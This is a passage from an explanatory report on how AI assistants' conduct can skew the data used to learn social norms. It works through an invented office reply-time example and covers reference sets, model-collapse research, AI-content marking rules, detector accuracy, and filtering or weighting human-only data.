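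Dated text can fill some of the gaps. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so messages, forum posts and advice columns from before then contain little chatbot prose. The date should come from an archive's record of when it captured the page, since a page can be reworded without its date changing. A developer can also question a language model trained only on text from before a cut-off date, or an old model whose weights someone has kept, about situations that no survey covered. Its answers are guesses based on what people wrote at the time, and the people who wrote most online are not a representative sample of any workplace.

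### Training data, penalty or alarm

The easiest way to use the set is to mix it into the data for every update. This requires no change to the learning method, and it gives the learner the detail of individual answers. But unless the developer fixes the set's share of the data, that share shrinks as new data accumulates. Suppose the office has 2,000 stored judgments and gains 2,000 messages a month, and the learner trains on everything so far. The stored judgments make up half the data after one month but only 8% after a year.

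The developer can avoid the dilution by adding to the learner's training objective a penalty that grows with the distance between the learner's estimate and the stored answer. Developers often use a similar penalty when they fine-tune a language model, to keep the new version close to the old one. The penalty's strength does not depend on how much new data arrives, and it can differ from norm to norm. A rule against reading a colleague's private messages could carry a heavy penalty, and the reply-time norm a light one that applies only when the estimate drifts more than two hours from the stored answer. But the developer has to choose these strengths with little evidence.

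The third use keeps the set out of training. Someone compares the learner's estimates with the stored answers and raises an alarm if they differ by more than an agreed amount. In the reply-time example with no other safeguard, an alarm set at two hours from the stored answer of 24 goes off in round 4, when the learner's estimate reaches 21.8 hours. The alarm doesn't prevent any change by itself, and it can't distinguish changes that AI caused from changes that the staff chose. But unlike mixing or a penalty, it doesn't interfere with the staff's own changes.

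A reference set becomes less reliable as a test if the developer keeps tuning against it. Suppose the developer trains several new versions of the learner, scores them on the reference set and installs the best one if it scores higher than the current version. Scores are partly luck, so a worse version can be installed. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes the case in which every candidate is worse than the current version by the same amount. Performance then falls each round, on average, by that amount times the chance that the developer accepts a candidate, even though every accepted candidate appeared to be an improvement. If the candidates are half a point worse and the developer accepts one in four of the ten rounds, the learner loses about two points while the developer records four improvements. Such mistakes become more likely with more candidates and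 less likely with more test items.

This calculation assumes fresh test items each round, but most developers reuse the same ones. Part of the current version's score then comes from luck on those items, so a new version needs a higher score to replace it than it would with fresh items. That may prevent some bad updates, but it may also keep a version in place that won partly by luck.

Splitting the reference set slows the rate at which repeated use makes it less useful as a test. Ziems and colleagues divided NormBank into 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing, and kept each pairing of setting and behavior within a single part. An office could also give the test portion to someone outside the development team, who would use it twice a year and report only whether the learner passed. Public datasets are a poor choice for this portion because a language model may already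 have been pretrained on them.

### Evidence from models that train on their own output

Most of the evidence for mixing in old data comes from research on model collapse, the deterioration of generative models that train on the output of earlier models. The experiments that changed the debate appear in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, who trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained a fresh model either on that collection alone or on all the collections so far, including the original stories. The error on test stories rose with each generation when new text replaced old, but stayed level or fell when text accumulated.

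Accumulation also enlarges the training set, so the researchers ran a control in which the set grew just as fast but contained only generated text. Without the original stories to prevent it, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

A proof for linear models explains why. If each generation trains only on the last one's output, every round adds the same amount of expected squared error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulate, the batch from round i is only 1/i of the pool, and it adds error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error is bounded. In the all-generated control, each round adds error in proportion to 1/i, and that sum grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

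The experiments have two limits that matter for norms. First, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the result shows that a loop can preserve its starting data whether or not AI wrote it. A reference set collected too late would preserve the AI influence in it just as well. Second, in the tests on pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. The models kept producing the main types of face, but details such as glasses disappeared.

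Later work mostly confirmed the result and made it more precise. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, analyzed a loop in which original data make up a constant share α of every training set. The part of their error bound that measures accumulated drift is proportional to (1 − (1 − α)^i)/α after i rounds. This factor levels off at 4 when α = 0.25 and at 100 when α = 0.01. As α approaches zero, the factor approaches i, so it keeps growing with every round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise reports that keeping real data in the training set mitigates collapse, provided the share is high enough.

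Some findings sound far more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained on real data alone. Much of the conflict comes from how papers define collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, so a model that stops improving has collapsed under one definition but not another. They argue that the catastrophic versions rest on unrealistic setups, chiefly the deletion of all earlier data, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously. For a norm learner, rare cases are situations that come up once a year, such as deciding how soon to write to a colleague after a death in the family. A reference set should include a larger share of these cases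 than occurs in practice.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) comes closest to the office's situation, because its learner cannot tell real data from generated data. The learner repeatedly estimates the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution from all the data so far. If the only real data are the original ones, the mean squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice its starting value, but it doesn't shrink to zero. If every new batch contains a fixed share of fresh real data, however small, the estimates converge on the true values, though more slowly once over half of each batch is generated.

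Turgeman and Tirer's result doesn't carry over to norms, because they draw every fresh real sample from the same distribution as the first. An office therefore still needs a reference set, even though fresh human messages arrive every day. Fu and colleagues also measure error against the original distribution, and *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), which sketches a simple model of drift in AI behavior, assumes a fixed distribution of human language. In the office, the human distribution changes, both because the assistants influence it through the indirect route and because people change it for their own reasons. When people change it for their own reasons, staying close to the original data is itself a mistake.

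The theorem also doesn't cover consistent bias. Turgeman and Tirer's estimate of the mean varies randomly but is correct on average. Assistants that always reply two hours early err in one direction, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimates speed up collapse. Keeping the old data is not enough to stop this. In another invented example, a pool starts with one batch of human replies that average 24 hours, and assistants then add batches of the same size, each two hours faster than the pool's current average. The first added batch lowers the average by 1 hour, the next by 2/3 of an hour, and the next by 1/2. After 10 added batches the average is just under 20 hours, and after 100 it is 15.6. It never stops falling, because the human batch becomes an ever smaller part of the pool. The developer has to keep the original data and also hold their weight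 constant.

### The reply-time example with a reference

In the reply-time example, let the stored answer of 24 hours have a fixed weight L in every update. The assistants still reply d = 2 hours sooner than the learner's estimate m, and human expectations h still move a tenth of the way toward their conduct. Only the learner's rule changes:

m′ = (1 − L)[(1 − p)h′ + p(m − d)] + 24L

Human expectations stop moving when the assistants do exactly what people expect, that is, when m − 2 = h. The human and the AI-generated data then both point to h, so the learner's rule reduces to m = (1 − L)h + 24L. Putting the two conditions together gives

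h = 24 − 2/L and m = 26 − 2/L.

The learner now stops drifting at two hours above what people expect. The values of a and p affect how long the office takes to reach the final values, but not the final values themselves. Minimizing L times the squared distance from 24 hours plus 1 − L times the squared distance from the fresh data gives the same formula.

| Weight of the reference, L | h after 20 rounds | m after 20 rounds | h in the end | m in the end |
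|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.93 | 16.80 | keeps falling | keeps falling |
| 0.25 | 20.00 | 20.61 | 16 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 21.13 | 22.43 | 20 | 22 |
| 1 | 22.24 | 24.00 | 22 | 24 |

A small weight on the reference set does surprisingly little to stop the drift. At L = 0.25, the norm still falls by eight hours, and below about 0.08 the formula puts the final expectation under zero. Even if the learner ignores all new data and keeps its estimate at 24 hours, people end up expecting a reply after 22 hours, because the reference set corrects only the estimate and the assistants still reply early.

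A developer who checks the learner only against current surveys could also wrongly conclude that the reference set made the learner worse, even though it stopped the drift. The learner's estimate ends up two hours from what people expect with the reference set, compared with 1.125 hours without it.

The drawback of a fixed reference appears when people change the norm themselves. Suppose L is 0.5 and the office has settled at 20 hours. The staff then agree that 26 hours would be fairer to part-time colleagues, and they immediately expect replies to take that long. The assitants keep replying at close to their old speed, because half of every update is still based on the reference value of 24 hours and the other half changes only gradually. After 10 rounds the expected time is back to 23 hours, and it eventually returns to 20. At L = 0.25, it takes about 17 rounds to undo half of such a change.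 With no reference, about five of the six extra hours would last, but the assistants' drift would also continue.

The example exaggerates this drawback because the people in it forget their reasons. Real staff who still had part-time colleagues would keep pushing for 26 hours, though they would be working against their own assistants, and the norm would probably settle somewhere in between.

### When people change their minds

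If this resistance were repeated across many norms and workplaces, it would resemble what Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) call lock-in in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In lock-in, one set of ideas becomes and stays dominant while the alternatives fade. They attribute it to feedback between people and AI, and their explanation doesn't involve a stored reference.

In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements of it. The AI system pools everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result, and each person treats the broadcast as independent evidence although it already includes their own belief. People therefore count the same evidence twice and become overconfident, the system pools their overconfident beliefs, and the error compounds. Let λ₁ be the weight the system gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person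 gives to the system's. Everyone arrives at the true number if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but the probability that they all do so is zero if it is greater than 1. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in natural language. One language model played both 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that could see all of their opinions. The simulated people consulted the authority repeatedly. On each of four topics, group opinion clustered near one end of the scale, and repeated runs gave the same pattern. But the instructions told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, so the simulation shows how lock-in might happen and gives little evidence about how easily real people would go along.

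The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a record of conversations between 167,062 users and a ChatGPT mirror site over about a year. They measured how varied the users' own messages were on moral, political and religious subjects. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, variety declined on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues are not sure why the drops occurred and want randomized trials to find out.

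Judging from the mathematical model, a fixed reference could both prevent and cause lock-in. A learner that gives half its weight to old judgments gives less to current ones, which lowers λ₁ and may bring the loop back under the threshold. But the unknown number in the model never changes, while real norms can. When a norm changes, a learner with a low λ₁ picks up the change slowly, and meanwhile the assistants keep presenting the old norm to everyone. Someone with the authority to change the reference by hand can still get around this, so the danger is greatest where nobody remembers that the reference exists.

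How much weight the reference set should have therefore depends on how fast the norm would change anyway, and there is little evidence about that. Ziems and colleagues say they have no data on how quickly NormBank will lose its reliability. Opinion polls show that even strongly held views can change within a generation. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996 and 71% in 2023, with a majority in favor for the first time in 2011. A reference set from 1996 would have misstated the majority view by then. Habits around messages may change much faster than opinions about a law, but an office will not know unless it starts keeping a record.

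Until it has one, it makes sense to set the reference set's weight in training by how much harm a mistake would do. Hardly anyone would want the rule against reading private messages to loosen because an assistant's habits had spread, so giving the set a heavy weight does little harm there. For reply times, where people often have good reasons to change, it is better to use the set as an alarm and give it little or no weight in training.

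### Situations the set does not cover, and entries that have expired

A survey can't cover every situation. The office's entries cover routine questions on working days, but eventually a message will arrive during a strike or from a colleague on parental leave. Relying on the most similar entry is risky because small differences can reverse a norm. In an example from Ziems and colleagues, drinking soda is fine for someone who is working and fine for a waiter, but not for a waiter who is working. When they trained models to label pairings of setting and behavior that were new to the models, the best one was right about 75% of the time, with three labels to choose from. Such predictions can suggest which questions to ask people next, but they are too unreliable to serve as a fixed anchor.

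It is safer to let an entry count only when the setting, the roles and the kind of request all match. When no entry matches on all three, the assistant should give the reference set no weight and either follow current evidence cautiously or ask its user. The developer should log these cases, because a growing share of them means that the set covers less of the work people do. The set will lack norms for the assistants' own conduct from the start, since these have no baseline from before AI.

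Each entry should also carry a review date, perhaps two years ahead for reply times and ten for private messages. An entry loses its weight in training if nobody has confirmed it by that date. It should lose its weight sooner if the situation it covers no longer occurs, or if the staff approve a new norm under the procedure in the written target. Nobody should retire an entry because the learner's judgments differ from it or because it keeps setting off the alarm, since the set exists to expose such differences.

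A retired entry stays in the archive, with the date and reason for its retirement, and the alarm test still reports on it separately. New answers go into a new dated set and never overwrite the old one. If more than a tenth of the entries are retired in a single year, someone should find out whether the office changed its mind on its own or because of the assistants.

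## Filtering out behavior produced by AI

A filter uses provenance, the record of who or what produced each piece of behavior, to keep AI conduct out of the evidence about people. A fixed reference set doesn't remove that conduct. In the reply-time example, the assistants' own conduct still makes up 40% of the learner's incoming data in each round, and the stored answers only counteract it. Filtering can narrow or close the direct route, but it leaves the indirect route open.

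### From a sent message to a training example

For the office's messages, filtering takes four steps.

1. Label the behavior when it happens. The program that sends a message can record whether a person typed it or an assistant drafted it. Once the message has gone out without a label, people can only guess from its text and timing.
2. Verify the label against a separate record, such as the assistant's activity log. The office can also pick 50 messages a month at random and ask the senders how they wrote them.
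3. Classify whatever has no label. Messages from clients, or from a phone with different software, will arrive without one. A statistical detector can estimate the probability that AI wrote them, but "unknown" should remain a possible answer.
4. Decide what the learner sees. The developer can delete AI-made items, set them aside in a separate store, or leave them in the data with a mark, which also makes it possible to reduce their weight instead of removing them.

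Setting aside messages labeled as AI-made is usually better than deleting them. Some labels will turn out to be wrong, and the developer can correct them only if the messages still exist. The AI-made messages are also the best record of how the assistants behaved. Without them, nobody could work out that the assistants reply two hours sooner than the norm they have learned.

### What each source of provenance can prove

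| Source | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own logs | What the operator's assistants did, and when | What other companies' assistants did |
| Identifier for an AI agent | Which agent acted, and for whom | Whether an action without an identifier was human |
| Signed request from an automated client | That the holder of a certain key sent the request | Whether an unsigned request came from a person |
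| Personhood credential | That the account belongs to a real person | Who or what wrote a given message from that account |
| Content credentials | What the signer recorded about a file's origin | The origin of a file that has lost this record |
| Watermark | That a system using this watermark generated the content | The origin of unmarked or edited content |
| Statistical detector | Nothing for certain, since it gives only a probability | Short messages, new models and mixed authorship |

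Most of these sources can show that AI was involved, but none can rule it out. A developer who assumes that every unlabeled message came from a person will therefore count unlabeled AI messages as evidence about people.

Logs are the best starting point for an office that runs its own assistants, because they record timing and inaction as well as text. But they don't capture that a reply was drafted with another chatbot and pasted in. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the European Union's code for marking AI content uses logging as the fallback where other marks are unreliable, such as in text.

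Identifiers are becoming more common because of the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The Commission (2026) suggests that agents could prove this with attestations held in the EU's digital identity wallets. But the duty doesn't cover exchanges between AI systems that never reach a person, or AI-written answers that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main party to the conversation. Such answers make up a large part of office correspondence.

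With signed requests, an automated client (a program that uses a website or service without a person at the keyboard) signs each request with a private key, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. With personhood credentials, an issuer instead checks that an applicant is a real person, and the applicant's account can then show the credential. Both kinds of proof are hard to forge, but whoever controls the key or the account can let something else use it. In the office, every account belongs to a real person, including the accounts from which assistants send replies, so personhood credentials wouldn't filter out anything.

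Content credentials attach a signed record of origin to a file, most often in a format called C2PA. They are widely used for pictures and video. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) reports TikTok's figure of more than 3 billion labeled videos, though this total includes videos labeled by their creators or by detection systems. A chat message usually has no file to carry such a record.

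A watermark is part of the content itself, and in text it works through word choice. A language model often has several equally good options for the next word, and the watermarking method uses a secret key to favor some of them slightly. A detector with the key then checks whether the favored words appear more often than they would by chance. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that image watermarks can survive cropping and compression, but modest rewriting can erase a text watermark. Even without rewriting, a five-word reply involves too few word choices to hold a detectable pattern.

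### The European duty to mark AI output

Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video in the EU have had to give the output a machine-readable mark and provide people with a way to detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, and William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that this transitional period has ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Hamit notes that nobody has to label content produced before August, so an office's older messages will stay unmarked.

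The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July (European Commission, 2026), and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the part for providers. The number of signatories measures commitment, but not how much AI-written text now carries a mark that anyone can find.

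Gaps seem likely. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, points out that no current technique meets all four of the law's criteria, which are effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to connect their detection tools. Until then, someone with a message of unknown origin may have to check it with one provider after another.

### How well detectors work

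Statistical detectors compare a text's wording with patterns learned from human and AI writing, and they need no cooperation from the company whose system wrote the text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) cites near-perfect figures from the vendors themselves, with Pangram claiming 99.98% accuracy on AI text and GPTZero claiming a 0.08% false positive rate.

Independent tests also found few false positives. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) tested both products on 200 human texts from before 2022, and neither flagged any, although a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of about 1.5%. General-purpose language models also do well as detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports false-positive rates near zero on 9,687 English documents of trusted human origin. The rate was somewhat higher on newer material, with one system, Carbon, flagging 0.5% of 812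 news articles that Pangram had labeled human. It is hard to say how many of those flags were mistakes, because researchers can be sure of human authorship mainly for texts that predate chatbots.

The share of AI text that detectors catch is much less stable. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts that a scientific journal had published by 2018. They trained detectors and set each one to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the same version they were tested on caught nearly all the rewrites. Detectors trained only on the vendor's earlier versions, as happens whenever a new model comes out, still caught more than 85% in 18 of 20 cases. In the other two cases, they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those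 by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. The same kind of detector had caught over 99% of the rewrites by Meta's previous version.

Training on every version doesn't fully solve this. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialized detectors side by side, they caught at least 98.6% of each model's rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Pangram wrongly flagged the fewest human abstracts, one of 5,000, but missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

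*Synthetic Sources*, by contrast, found that Pangram and GPTZero caught every AI text in its sample, including texts from recent models. The most likely explanation is that those models generated the texts, whereas the models in the other experiment rewrote human writing, which is closer to what an office assistant does with a rough draft. Detectors also disagree on ordinary material. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) took 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI, and GPTZero labeled 108 of them human.

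The developer therefore has to test the detector again after every update to the model behind the assistants, because a drop in the detector's catch rate can look like a drop in AI use. Suppose AI writes 40% of the messages, and the detector catches 99% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It then flags about 40% of all messages. If an update cuts the catch rate to 3.8%, the detector flags only about 2%, and a developer who trusts the old catch rate will conclude that the staff have almost stopped using AI. People can also often evade detection on purpose, so a detector is a weak safeguard wherever someone has a reason to hide AI use.

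### Conduct that carries no mark

Almost all of this research concerns prose, but much of the conduct that norms govern isn't prose. A lane change has no wording to analyze, and only the car's log can show whether the driver or the software decided to make it. A price offer may be a single number. An assistant may also decide that a message needs no answer, in which case there is no text to watermark.

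The European duty has the same limit. According to the European Commission's guidelines, synthetic content doesn't include an agent's web requests and browser actions, short strings of numbers or letters, or messages that pass only between machines. These exceptions make sense for a law meant to protect people from deception, but even full compliance would leave a norm learner without labels for most of what agents do. For that unlabeled behavior, the developer depends on logs and on agents that identify themselves.

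Even where there is text, it may be the wrong thing to examine. The learner in the office needs to know how long people take to reply. A text detector may correctly report that AI wrote a message, even though the sender thought about it for a day before sending it. It may also report that a person wrote a message when an assistant chose when to send it.

### Labeling mixed cases

Much office behavior is mixed, as when a person sends what an assistant drafted, and detectors handle such cases worst. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. Few were wrongly labeled "AI", but GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and low-confidence results also counted. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports the same difficulty in scientific peer review.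 Definitions also vary, so labels from two products may not mean the same thing. *Frontier models need only one text* notes that Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after the editing passes a threshold, which differs from the definition in its own benchmarks.

It helps to label each decision separately instead of the whole message. Five labels are enough:

- *person*, if no AI system made or proposed the choice;
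- *changed*, if AI proposed something and a person altered it;
- *accepted*, if AI proposed something and a person let it stand;
- *AI*, if the system acted without asking;
- *unknown*.

In the office, the choices that matter most are when a reply goes out and how it is worded.

| What happened | Timing | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ana writes a reply and sends it | Person | Person |
| Ana writes a reply, and software corrects the spelling | Person | Person |
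| Ana asks for a draft, rewrites part of it and sends it that evening | Person | Changed |
| The assistant drafts a reply and prompts Ana, who sends it at once | Accepted | Accepted |
| The assistant suggests replying now, but Ana waits until the next day and writes her own reply | Changed | Person |
| Ana writes at midnight, and the assistant decides to hold the message until morning | AI | Person |
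| The assistant replies without asking | AI | AI |
| The assistant decides that a message needs no reply | AI | None |
| A client replies, and nobody knows with what tools | Unknown | Unknown |

A learner of the reply-time norm uses only the timing column. It includes the *person* entries, excludes the *AI* entries and keeps the *accepted* entries in a separate set. If Ana sends a ready draft after two minutes, she evidently thinks a quick answer is acceptable, but we can infer little from this about how long she would otherwise have taken or how long she thinks a colleague may take.

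The developer should keep the *changed* entries with their label, since few other entries in a log come as close to a stated judgment. When Ana leaves a finished draft until the next day, or deletes "as soon as possible" from it, she has seen what the assistant would do and rejected it.

Software can assign most of the labels by comparing the draft with the sent text and checking who set the time. For the spelling case, developers can use the boundary in the Commission's guidelines, which count grammar and minor polishing as standard editing but exclude changes that affect meaning, style or intent. That boundary works for a norm about timing but is too loose for one about politeness, because a small stylistic correction can determine whether a message reads as a request or an order. A developer who studies politeness should count such corrections as *changed* or *accepted*. The same labels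 would suit survey answers, which people can also have an AI write.

### Filtering in a training loop

Two experiments from 2025 tested filters in the kind of loop that can cause model collapse. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on a mixture of Wikipedia text and text that earlier generations of the same model had written. Their method used a detector of machine-generated text and had no access to the true origin of a passage or the proportions of the mixture.

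Drayson and colleagues' detector was trained on human documents from ten fields and the output of 27 language models. It was right 94.8% of the time on similar text and 86.1% of the time on text from new fields and an unfamiliar model. They used it to weight passages rather than delete them, giving lower weights to those with a higher estimated probability of being machine-made. They then drew a new training set at random according to those weights. The new set was one and a half times the size of the original pool, and no passage could appear in it more than ten times.

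Over the nine generations after the initial one, models trained on the whole pool got worse at predicting unseen text, as measured by perplexity (lower is better), while models trained on resampled data did not. Resampling helped most for GPT-2 with unrestricted random sampling and equal amounts of human and generated text, where final perplexity was about 26% lower than with training on the whole pool. In the other 11 combinations of model, sampling method and mixture, it was between 1.5% and 7.4% lower.

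The resampled models even outperformed models trained with a perfect filter that removed all generated text, when the data contained equal amounts of human and generated text. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text has value, though part of the advantage may come from the larger training set. The finding doesn't carry over to norms. A model can learn about language from a fluent sentence whoever wrote it, but an assistant's reply after 22 hours isn't evidence of what people expect, however human it looks. Resampling would favor the assistant messages that look most human. Still, the experiment shows that an imperfect detector can protect a training loop, at least for models of 117 million and 360 million parameters.

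Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, selected training pictures without using labels or a detector. They trained image generators in a loop in which real and generated pictures accumulated, but each new model could train on only a fixed number of them. Their main method, greedy selection, starts with a random picture and repeatedly adds the remaining picture that is farthest from its nearest neighbor among those already chosen. They measured distance using a separate image-recognition model.

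By the eighth round, this had reduced a standard measure of the difference between generated and real pictures from 75.7 to 44.7 in one comparison. In a test on photographs of faces, 65% of the selected pictures were real, compared with 12.5% under random selection. Although the method did not test whether pictures were real, it favored real ones because they were more spread out than the generated ones, which had gathered in tight clusters.

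Selecting for variety, though a strength elsewhere, is a serious fault in learning norms, because how often people do something is evidence about the norm and this method discards it. For example, if nine colleagues answer after 23 to 25 hours and a tenth, back from vacation, answers after 120, the first two replies that greedy selection picks will always include the vacationer's and will average about 72 hours. Assistants whose behavior varied more than people's would also pass the filter easily. Selection for variety could still help an office decide which unusual situations to ask people about, but it shouldn't supply the data the learner uses to estimate a norm.

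### The filter in the reply-time example

Suppose a share p of the data comes from AI, and a filter catches a share c of it while wrongly removing a share w of the human data. The AI share of what remains is

r = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − w)].

In the office, AI writes 40 of every 100 messages (p = 0.4). A filter that removes 90% of the AI messages and mistakenly removes 5% of the human ones leaves 4 AI messages and 57 human ones, so r, the AI share of what remains, is 6.6%. With r in place of p, the earlier formula gives a fall in human expectations of ad/(1 − r(1 − a)) hours a round. The filter slows the drift from 0.31 hours a round to 0.21.

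The table adds three cases that use the error rates Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Muse-Glimmer. Those rates come from scientific abstracts, so applying them to a hypothetical office only illustrates their effect.

| Filter | AI data caught | Human data removed | AI share left | Drift per round (hours) | h after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0.31 | 17.93 |
| Detector that predates the new model | 3.8% | 1% | 39.3% | 0.31 | 17.98 |
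| One detector trained on all versions | 66.2% | 0.8% | 18.5% | 0.24 | 19.25 |
| The filter in the example | 90% | 5% | 6.6% | 0.21 | 19.76 |
| 23 detectors side by side | 98.6% | 11.9% | 1.0% | 0.20 | 19.96 |
| Perfect filter | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.20 | 20.00 |

An outdated detector is practically useless, but a good one helps nearly as much as a perfect one. Once a detector catches about 90% of AI behavior, improving it further makes almost no difference here, because the remaining 0.20 hours come from the indirect route.

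A perfect filter can remove p(1 − a) of the drift, which is 36% in the office example. If AI produced 80% of the data, the unfiltered drift would be 0.71 hours a round and a perfect filter would remove 72% of it. Filtering therefore matters more as agents become more common. It would matter most if people ignored the assistants entirely (a = 0). The example's filter would then cut the learner's lasting error from 1.33 hours to 0.14, or about eight minutes.

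A comparison with fresh surveys shows a small error when there is no filter. With a perfect filter, it would no longer show that error, but the norm would still fall by four hours in 20 rounds.

### Errors that fall on particular people

So far we have assumed that the filter wrongly removes a random 5% of human messages, which loses some data but doesn't bias the estimate. Real errors are seldom spread so evenly, and Nakajima and Mizuno note reports that false flags affect some writers more than others. Any detector that judges by style will remove more messages from people whose style resembles AI output.

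Suppose that a fifth of the staff write in an AI-like style and expect a reply within 30 hours, and that everyone else expects one within 22.5. The average is 24. The filter wrongly removes a quarter of the messages from the first group and none from the others, which is again 5% of the human data. The average of what remains is 23.68 hours. The learner therefore underestimates people's patience, and the assistants act on that estimate in every round. If the gap between the groups persists, the norm falls by 0.24 hours a round instead of 0.21, so the skew cancels nearly a third of what the filter gained. If the impatient staff had been the ones with the AI-like style, the skew would have happened to slow the drift.

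The worst filter is one that uses the quantity the learner is trying to estimate. For example, a filter that discards every reply sent within a minute, on the assumption that an assistant wrote it, also removes people who answer at once, so the learned norm is slower than the real one. The filter should use logs or wording when the norm is about timing, and logs or timing when it is about wording.

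A style detector may also remove people who have picked up their phrasing from assistants. This is an unreliable way to filter out AI's indirect influence, because the detector can't distinguish these people from those who always wrote that way. Even people who did pick up an assistant's phrasing may not have changed their expectations about reply times.

The office can measure the skew by running the detector on messages from the month before the assistants arrived and counting the false flags by team and by first language. If the detector removes a quarter of one group's messages, the office can count each remaining message from that group as 1.33 messages, which restores the average of 24 hours. This works only if the removed messages resemble the remaining ones. If the detector mostly removes the group's long, careful replies, and those are also its slowest, the corrected average will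 still be too low.

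## Giving more weight to interactions between humans only

A developer can keep doubtful data but give more weight to human-only interactions, in which no AI system acted, drafted or advised. The developer can identify these interactions with the same provenance labels that a filter uses. Doubtful data, such as a reply that someone accepted from an assistant's draft or a message of unknown origin, may still carry some information about the norm. Some situations are also so rare that deleting every doubtful case would leave almost nothing to learn from.

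This standard requires both sides of an exchange to be free of AI, so it is stricter than checking whether a person typed a message. If people write 22% of their messages without AI, independently of one another, only about 5% of exchanges between two people qualify.

### What a weight gains and what it costs

Suppose the office's log holds 10,000 exchanges, of which 500 are human-only. (These figures are invented, like all the office figures below.) If exchange i has reply time xᵢ and weight wᵢ, the weighted estimate of the norm is

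Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ.

If each of the 500 human-only exchanges gets a weight of 10 and each of the other 9,500 gets a weight of 1, the human-only exchanges' share of the total weight rises from 5% to 34% (5,000 of 14,500).

The cost is that the estimate depends more heavily on a few cases, so chance affects it more. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise estimate:

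(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

The effective sample size here is 14,500² / (500 × 100 + 9,500 × 1), or about 3,500. The office's estimate from 10,000 exchanges is only as precise as one from about 3,500 equally weighted exchanges.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how far the other exchanges are from the human norm. In the table, their replies come two hours too early on average, and individual reply times have a standard deviation of 12 hours.

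| Weight of a human-only exchange | Human-only share of the weight | Effective sample size | Typical error from chance (hours) | Error from the fast replies (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10,000 | 0.12 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 34% | 3,534 | 0.20 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 84% | 707 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Delete all others | 100% | 500 | 0.54 | 0 |

For a norm with this much data, deletion is much better than a weight of 10. The weight that minimizes the total squared error is about 265, which has nearly the same effect as deletion.

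A rare situation, such as writing to a bereaved colleague, might have five human-only exchanges and 95 others. Deleting the others leaves a typical error of 5.4 hours, because five cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Keeping them and giving each human-only exchange a weight of about 3.6 reduces the error to 2.2 hours, and equal weights would give an error almost as low. A single weight for the whole log would therefore be far too low for routine messages or too high for rare ones.

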